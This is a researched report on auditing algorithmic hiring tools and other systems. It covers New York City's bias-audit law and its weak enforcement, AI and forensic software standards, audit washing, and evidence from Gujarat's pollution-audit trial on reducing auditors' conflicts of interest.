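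Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. Among 1,000 applicants, the rule applies to groups of fewer than 20 people, whose impact ratios would be very imprecise anyway. But among 500,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 9,000, while among 200, the auditor would have to include a group of five. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often gave no ratios for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander applicants, or for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants.

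### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to find every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position.

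The collection is probably incomplete. Some employers overwrote their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a copy. The team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. When the team counted each breakdown (by sex, by race or by both) separately, 23% of the breakdowns included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those breakdowns, the low ratio was for a non-white group compared with a white one, and the others showed no clear pattern.

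An audit of many groups will often produce a low ratio by chance, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Most individual ratios were above 0.8. The smaller collection that Wright and colleagues studied had 13 distinct reports containing 386 ratios, or about 30 each, and 96% of those ratios were above 0.8. A report with that many ratios can easily include a low one even if nearly all the others are high.

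#### Pooled data and invented data

Three-quarters of the reports used "historical data", or records from real use of the tool. The law lets an auditor combine records from several employers, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. In principle, an employer that supplied 200 of 50,000 records could post the results as its own audit, even if its threshold was much higher than the other employers'. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report.

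The team also found identical results in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and these audits probably drew on some of the same analyses. Every duplicate the team found came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data across employers could explain the duplicates, and the law allows it, but a reader who sees four favourable reports may think the tool was tested four times.

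Another 16% of reports used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The city has set no standard for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where the data came from. The team could not identify the type of data used in the remaining 9%.

Some of the test data had no evident connection to real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group the same chance of being above the median, so with enough invented applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

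#### Errors and broad claims

An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the law's definition, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these came from DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where the comparison group sometimes didn't have the highest rate because of how DCI combined the data. In another audit, the auditor apparently chose the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

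This choice can raise the other ratios too. If the highest rate is 0.6 but the auditor divides by 0.5, a group with a selection rate of 0.42 gets a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

Some reports gave selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. The team could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, though employers must publish it. They could not find the job or position in 62%, but the law doesn't require employers to publish that.

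Companies made broad claims despite these weaknesses. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, but readers can't tell whether it failed others whose providers chose not to publish the results.

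### Applicants whose group is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing information from names or other data. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's selection rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool had rejected every one of them. It would be highest if they all belonged to it and the tool had selected every one. The true rate must therefore lie between

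*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Dividing both by the highest selection rate of any group gives bounds on the impact ratio, provided that the highest rate itself doesn't change.

Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, another 40 applicants' group is unknown, and the highest selection rate is 0.5. The auditor reports a ratio of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. But if all 40 belong to this group, its real rate could be as low as 45/140 ≈ 0.32 if none of them were selected, or as high as 85/140 ≈ 0.61 if all were. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. If it is above 1, this group has the highest rate, and the auditor should compare the other groups with it.

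The range depends heavily on what one assumes about the 40 people:

| Assumption | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of the 40 could belong to the group | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| The group makes up a fifth of known applicants, so 8 of the 40 belong to it | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Any number could belong to it, but the auditor knows that the tool selected 18 of the 40 | 0.74 | 1.07 |

Among the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption. The figure falls to 28% under the second assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

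Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the people whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group, and describe their bounds as demonstrative. They also doubt the second assumption, because earlier research suggests that these people differ from the rest. The figures show that many published ratios are too uncertain to establish that a tool meets the 0.8 threshold, even before allowing for sampling error. Neither figure estimates how many tools fall below it.

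The last row of the table shows an easy improvement, which is to count how many applicants of unknown group the tool selected. An auditor can do this because the employer has the tool's result for every applicant. The law doesn't require this count, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it. In the example, it narrows the range by more than 40% without anyone having to guess an applicant's race.

### Why so few employers published an audit

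About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Surveys suggest automated hiring tools are widespread, so these numbers look very low.

An employer without a published audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions. It may also have posted the audit where the students looking for it didn't find it. An employer with no notice on its website may have sent notices by email or post, which the law allows. But some employers may have broken the law, for example because they didn't know about it, or because they had an audit done and decided to keep it private.

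Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance, because only the employer knows which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties under the law. The 5% is therefore the share of employers that visibly complied, and nobody can use it to calculate how many violated the law.

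Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year, assuming one violation a day, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 might rather risk the fine than give potential plaintiffs evidence. It could also give the score less weight so the law no longer applies. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered may help explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. If so, the published audits make hiring tools in the city look fairer than they are.

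### What the auditors experienced

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) describes a study in which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the research organisation Data & Society interviewed about 15 auditors and other experts between June 2023 and January 2024. The auditors often had trouble getting the data they needed and had no clear standards for what their role should be.

The trouble with data is striking because an impact ratio requires only each applicant's result and group. Part of the difficulty is that the final law made employers responsible for having an audit, whereas early drafts gave that duty to the companies that develop and sell the tools. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor the auditor it hires usually has direct access to the tool's software or training data. An auditor who finds a low ratio may therefore be unable to investigate the cause.

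One interviewee, who worked for a company that helps clients prepare for audits, said lobbying had also narrowed the law's scope. Gerchick and colleagues, summarising the research paper based on the same interviews, write that industry pressure influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of disability, pregnancy and age from the audits. Auditors also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that dishonest companies could choose favourable data. For example, the city doesn't prescribe the period an audit must cover, although the auditor should explain any limits on the data. An employer could calculate its ratio for several periods and submit the best one, even if that result was due to chance.

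The law had some benefits. It created a standard test that every auditor could use, and auditors reported that it had led some companies to adopt broader measures for responsible AI. However, these auditors sell audits and related services, and the study didn't independently check their claim. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed first attempt that would help improve later ones.

Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of third-party audits that made hiring fairer. The interviews are good evidence that the system was weak, as is the fact that the researchers knew of only about 20 employers that had published an audit. This evidence is less useful for judging the law's effect on hiring, because nobody compared selection rates before and after the law.

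### The State Comptroller's audit of the enforcement agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which carries out such audits and so has an interest in how strictly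 the city enforces the law.

The 17 potential violations suggest that the city's reviewers missed a lot. But they are only potential violations, and one company could account for several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. DLA Piper adds that the reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies in the review came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. The review therefore could not have found the most obvious kind of violation, an employer using a covered tool without publishing an audit.

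The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and the complaint system worked poorly. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department's guidance also asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer never told them about it.

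The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because it had received very few complaints and most of the test calls had been misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints, review audits more thoroughly, monitor whether employers have annual audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It would not commit to studying why there were so few complaints, setting up a process to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

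Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that it could do so but rarely did. The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, which suggests that the law was not the main obstacle.

The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity in 2026, and that it now has a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of several early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech that autumn, according to the newspaper The Chief's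 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

A larger staff could catch random test data or a ratio calculated against the wrong group, since both are visible in a published report. To find employers that should have published an audit but didn't, the department would have to ask them which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

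## Audit standards and how practice falls short of them

New York City's law prescribes a calculation but leaves auditors to decide much else, such as which months of data to use. Standards, which are published requirements that a committee of specialists has agreed on, could settle such questions. Following them is usually voluntary, but a law or contract can require it.

### Four kinds of standard

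Standards for AI apply to different things, and a company can meet one without showing anything about what the others cover.

| What the standard covers | Example | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|
| How an organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has policies, responsible staff and procedures for its AI |
| How certifiers check that management | ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier has competent staff and suitable procedures |
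| How to test a system | ASB 018, for DNA-analysis software | Somebody ran the required tests on the software |
| How to conduct an audit | ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard | The auditor gathered and weighed evidence in the prescribed way |

ISO and the IEC, which sets standards for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that audit and certify these management systems.

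Suppose the provider of the hiring tool wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier checks whether the provider has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses how its tools affect people, and corrects the problems it finds. These procedures can prevent faults. If the provider had required a second person to approve every change to the cleaning script, it might not have lost 750 records without noticing.

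But the certifier judges the organisation and need not test any particular model. The provider might have a procedure for calculating impact ratios every quarter and discussing the low ones. If its staff calculated the ratio of 0.77 for version 3.2, discussed it and decided to wait, they followed the procedure, and the provider could keep its certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 makes such a certificate better evidence about the provider's management, but not about the model. Conversely, a small company with few written procedures may have an excellent model.

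### ASB 018, a standard for DNA software

A standard for testing addresses more directly whether a system works. Jin and colleagues studied one such standard, ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. It covers probabilistic genotyping software, which US forensic laboratories use to analyse complex DNA evidence, such as a mixture of several people's DNA.

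An analyst gives the software data from the crime scene and from a suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed with its probability if the suspect did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say that 91 US laboratories use it.

Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, partly to find out which kinds of sample it can handle. Two federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. Another treated compliance with ASB 018 as a reason to admit the evidence.

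Jin and colleagues analysed five test reports, totalling more than 280 pages, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They checked each report against every requirement in ASB 018 that contains the word "shall". All five reports complied when ambiguous wording was given its most permissive reading. They then compared the reports with the aims of ASB 018, which they inferred from its text and factsheet, and found shortcomings at all five stages of the audit.

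| Stage | Aim | What the reports showed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with its user, on samples like those in real cases | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Criteria | Set expectations beforehand that the results could fail to meet | All five stated that the ratio for true contributors "should be high" |
| Testing | Measure performance on varied samples, and on enough of them | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person |
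| Judgement | Decide which results are unacceptable and restrict use accordingly | None used the software's errors to rule out any type of sample |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check and reproduce the work | Reports often described samples as "varying" and left out important details |

The shortcut with the number of contributors matters because analysts often get that number wrong. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of the software's false negatives came from such samples. The Palm Beach and Maryland tests excluded this source of error, which their analysts can't avoid in real cases. The New York report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory did not test this.

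Without a criterion for acceptable error rates, almost any result can look acceptable. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". An earlier New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". None of the reports mentioned what error rates prosecutors or defence lawyers would accept.

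It is not always clear who did the testing. Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that the software's developer submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 requires the laboratory to validate the software but does not specify which tasks the laboratory must do itself.

### Wording that asks for very little

Jin and colleagues trace many of these gaps to vague verbs and missing steps. The last column of the table shows how their recommendations apply to four of the requirements.

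| Wording in ASB 018 | What could satisfy it | A firmer requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" precision | Pointing to tests of an earlier version, as Palm Beach did | Measure precision on the version that analysts will use |
| "Consider the effect" of misjudging the number of contributors | Noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls | Measure how misjudgements change the error rates |
| Perform "sufficient studies" | Testing two samples | Set the number of samples beforehand and justify it |
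| Test samples that "represent" the laboratory's casework | Stating that the software is fit for its purpose | Write down the range of casework before choosing samples |

ASB 018 also refers to the software's "limitations" without defining the word or requiring laboratories to list any. It defines the system as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst.

Only Maryland claimed compliance, and three of the reports are older than ASB 018, so the study does not show that five laboratories tried to follow the standard and failed. But if reports from before the standard can satisfy it, those laboratories would not have had to change much to comply. A stricter assessor might have failed some of them. The sample is also small and uniform. All five reports concern STRmix, and Jin and colleagues expect about 100 such reports to exist. Two of the researchers frequently testify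 as expert witnesses in criminal cases, so they know the software well but may also have firm views about it.

Jin and colleagues recommend that the people who write a standard state what they want from each stage of an audit, then work out the least an auditor could do to comply. The requirements should specify who does each task, the minimum work required, and any steps that later work depends on. Jin and colleagues also warn against fitting a standard too closely to what its users already do. Laboratories may want to save resources, while defence lawyers may want fuller documentation, so both should help write the standard.

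### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sounder than anyone has shown it to be. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", where a company takes trivial steps to gain a reputation for protecting the environment. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu describe several causes of audit washing in their paper for the German Marshall Fund.

Some companies audit themselves without clear standards. For example, Meta commissioned or carried out an assessment of Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar, and critics regarded the assessment as "ethics washing".

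An outside reviewer doesn't necessarily help if the company sets the criteria. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to get an outside assessment of their privacy programmes, but these assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it in several cases during the same period.

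Goodman and Trehu also blame the lack of consequences. In 2020 outside auditors published an 89-page report on Facebook's civil rights record in the United States that criticised its decisions on hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all, and nothing obliged it to go further. This is a weaker example of audit washing, because such a critical report hardly made Facebook look good, but it suggests that even a frank audit may change little if the company can choose which findings to act on.

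### The yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of harm from their services every year and take steps to reduce them. An external auditor must check that they have complied. As Goodman and Trehu explained in 2022, the auditor has to verify that the platform made an assessment and that its measures are "coherent with its own findings", but does not have to assess the risks independently. These audits resemble the American privacy assessments in that much of the benchmark comes from the company's own work.

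The Act did not set out a detailed method either. Deloitte, one of the firms preparing to do these audits, wrote that platforms and their auditors would need to consider the format, approach and methodology themselves. The European Commission adopted procedural rules in 2023 that call for reasonable assurance, the higher of the accountants' two levels, but an auditor can give that assurance even if the benchmark is undemanding.

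The Act allows three opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Suppose a video platform finds that it recommends posts about self-harm to teenagers and responds by adding a filter that parents can switch on, but hardly any parents do. An auditor who requires only a written assessment and a relevant measure for every risk would give a positive opinion. One who requires evidence that teenagers now see fewer such posts would give a negative opinion. The two auditors agree on the facts but apply different benchmarks, so readers can compare their opinions only if both reports state the benchmark used.

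The Act also gives approved researchers a way to get data from platforms. They could use it to measure what teenagers actually see, whichever benchmark the auditor chose.

### What auditors reported in 2022, and what has changed

When Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, most auditors had no common standard to follow. The head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers, "There are literally no standards." The survey received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Only 7% of practitioners, probably three or four people, used a standardised framework and set of tools.

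Auditors also favoured what they could measure. While 77% checked accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, only 51% examined the company and the engineering process behind the system. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make. Respondents were mainly American and the survey was in English, so the results may not describe auditing elsewhere.

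Three-quarters of respondents described regulation of AI audits as "not or barely present". That is no longer true in New York City or the EU, where some audits are now compulsory. Auditors also have more documents to work from, including the two ISO/IEC standards and the criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York's law. Standards for testing whether a system is biased have progressed less, as the European work shows.

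### The European standards in late 2026

The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it gets a "legal presumption of conformity", according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. Authorities then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

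The first of these standards for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards are late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) described the progress of most of them on 10 July.

| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
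| Quality management | EN 18286 | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; public consultation in Germany until 11 November |
| Record-keeping (logging) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; public consultation until 20 August |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; public consultation until 30 July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft; with the Commission in July, before a consultation planned for September |
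| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Draft; with the Commission in July, before a consultation planned for September |

StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* also lists a draft framework for conformity assessment, prEN 18285.

EN 18286 changes little for an auditor of the hiring tool, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything." EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" here means compliance. The standard therefore has a narrower purpose than ISO/IEC 42001, although its draft included an annex comparing the two, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* shows. An auditor cannot use either standard to determine whether the training data satisfy Article 10, or how large a gap between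 women and men is acceptable.

The bias standard should be more useful. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the draft covers how to assess and treat bias, whether it comes from the data or the algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system".

Referring to the specification is useful because only the specification shows which preferences are intentional. A tool for hiring nurses, for example, should favour people with nursing qualifications. But if the final standard relied on the specification alone, a provider could leave out a bias it preferred not to investigate, such as one against people with career breaks. Article 10 of the Act limits that freedom by requiring providers to address biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

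Auditors already have some guidance. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies under the Act, mentions a 2024 document on treating unwanted bias in machine learning. The document is a technical specification, not a full standard, so following it does not create the legal presumption.

Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. They also said the Commission would check each standard before its public consultation, which probably explains why it had the drafts on bias and data quality in July. The European Union cited the "delayed preparation of standards" in the law that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

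A non-governmental organisation complained that these private bodies were writing standards with far-reaching effects and that the Commission had not done enough to make the process open and inclusive. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration on 25 November, but two days later its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. Cost is another barrier. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management, whereas anyone can download ASB 018 for free.

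### Flexible or exact standards

In the 2022 survey, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define explicitly what an audit entails, and 53% preferred standards and guidelines without specific definitions. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses", while Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, worried that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly.

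Flexible standards suit a field in which systems differ so much. A laboratory that never analyses five-person DNA mixtures gains little from testing them, and a measure that works for a hiring tool may be meaningless for a sepsis model. An exact rule can also be a bad one. New York's rule compares scores with the median, which might not be the threshold employers use. Goodman and Trehu add that companies may do no more than a measurable standard requires, because they have little reason to. Companies may also avoid looking for problems that could count against them in an audit.

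Exact standards are useful mainly because a system can clearly fail them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine government algorithms against a published framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. At least two auditors examined each agency, using documents, interviews and observation. Six of the nine algorithms did not meet the requirements. The agencies could respond with further documents before a reassessment, but they did not choose the criteria. The auditors were examining the government's own systems, and a private company might have given them less access.

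A standard can specify the steps exactly without fixing the numbers. Jin and colleagues want each laboratory to state an acceptable error rate that its results could fail to meet, but they don't ask ASB 018 to impose one rate on every laboratory. For the hiring tool, a similar standard could require the provider to name the groups, set a minimum impact ratio before the test, apply the thresholds that employers actually use, and state what it will do if the tool falls short.

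The weakness is that a provider could set its minimum at 0.5. If the provider published the figure and its reasons, customers and applicants could object, but applicants have little power to change it. A regulator should set the minimum if a low one could seriously harm people who have no say in it.

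## Who selects, pays and checks the auditor

Even an exact standard doesn't help if the auditor won't report that a system fails it. If the provider of the hiring tool chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to report a failure, because the provider can hire somebody else next year.

### How an audited organisation can influence the result

A conflict of interest can affect an audit even if nobody lies. For example, the provider could ask three audit firms how they would treat applicants who left the question about sex blank, then hire the one whose method gives a ratio of 0.82 instead of 0.77.

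*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on such conflicts from other industries. Drivers are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car, and stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

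A company can also influence an audit through its scope. In the pymetrics audit, the company helped frame the questions. HireVue's auditors reviewed the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. A company that controls publication can delay a report, keep it private or ask for softer wording.

Raji and colleagues write that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the audited organisation picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the findings.

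### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator.

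Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking the measurements properly would usually have cost more than that, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

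The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the work | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings |
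| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The repeat checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that had ordinary audits, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

#### Effects on false reporting

At the plants with ordinary audits, the colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), while the colleges found 19% in that range. The auditors had apparently invented readings low enough to comply but not low enough to raise suspicion.

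The reforms cut the 29-point excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported some false readings, placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

The improvement is hard to explain by better auditors choosing to join the scheme, because some firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed group than at plants under the old system. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when their income no longer depended on the plant.

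#### Effects on pollution

Average pollution at the plants with reformed audits fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was small and could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants also influenced the average, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. They probably did so because accurate reports of their pollution were likely to lead to penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

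Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual reforms. Auditors' reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They expect the reforms to work best together. An auditor with higher pay and no checks could keep the money, and an auditor assigned at random for too low a fee still could not afford to do the work. The trial also lasted only two years, and in a longer scheme the people doing the repeat checks might collude with the auditors.

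### What carries over to algorithms

Auditors of hiring tools have much the same conflict of interest, and the basic remedy is also much the same. A regulator could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each provider at random, and pay the firms from a fund that all providers contribute to. A second firm could then repeat a random 20% of audits. A firm that did ten audits a year would have about an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

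Some repeat checks of hiring decisions would be easier than the checks in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions can change between readings. Two auditors who apply the same rules to the same frozen log of decisions should calculate the same impact ratio. The second auditor should also trace a new sample of applicants, in case the log is incomplete.

If 0.80 became a legal pass mark, the regulator could also look for a suspicious number of ratios just above it. That alone would not prove misconduct, since providers might have adjusted their tools until they barely passed. Repeat checks would help distinguish misconduct from such adjustments, as they did in Gujarat.

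Other parts of the trial apply less well to algorithmic audits, because many of these depend on judgement, while pollution has legal limits and established methods of measurement. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a provider's risk assessment is adequate. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor would then reward the first for guessing the second's opinion, so the bonus is better suited to calculations.

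Honest reporting also needs consequences. New York City's law sets no minimum ratio, so an honest report of a low ratio would bring no penalty under it. The reforms also would not make employers publish missing audits. In the trial, about 70% of plants submitted an audit under each system, with no clear difference between the two.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it gives no basis for predicting that the same reforms would cut false reports about algorithms by 80%.

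### An oversight board, accreditation, access and publication

Raji and colleagues propose a wider set of reforms for AI audits, based on how other industries organise theirs.

The main proposal is an audit oversight board, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would supervise auditors, set the scope and standards of their work, and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also require companies to change auditors regularly and bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. One study found that its inspections improved audits partly because weaker auditors left the market. But listed companies still generally choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB is a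 better precedent for checking auditors than for selecting them.

The second reform is accreditation, which the accrediting body can withdraw. Every scheme in Raji and colleagues' survey that lets the audited organisation choose and pay the auditor requires accreditation. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation through a professional body to a government licence, because licensing tends to reduce how many people offer a service and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed.

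Accreditation is not enough, since certified auditors produced the false reports in Gujarat. It can show that an auditor is able to do the work, but the auditor also needs a reason to do it honestly. Competence still matters. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

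The third reform is to protect auditors' access. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and the German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its research on Instagram. Accredited auditors could have limited legal immunity, which they would lose if they misused what they learned. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already offers a model for access, in which companies submit face-recognition systems for testing through an interface that protects the underlying software.

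Finally, auditors would file every report in a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted readers. The register would resemble the US database of company filings, where investors can see who audited a company and read the audit report. It would also have spared the team looking for New York's bias audits hundreds of hours of searching.

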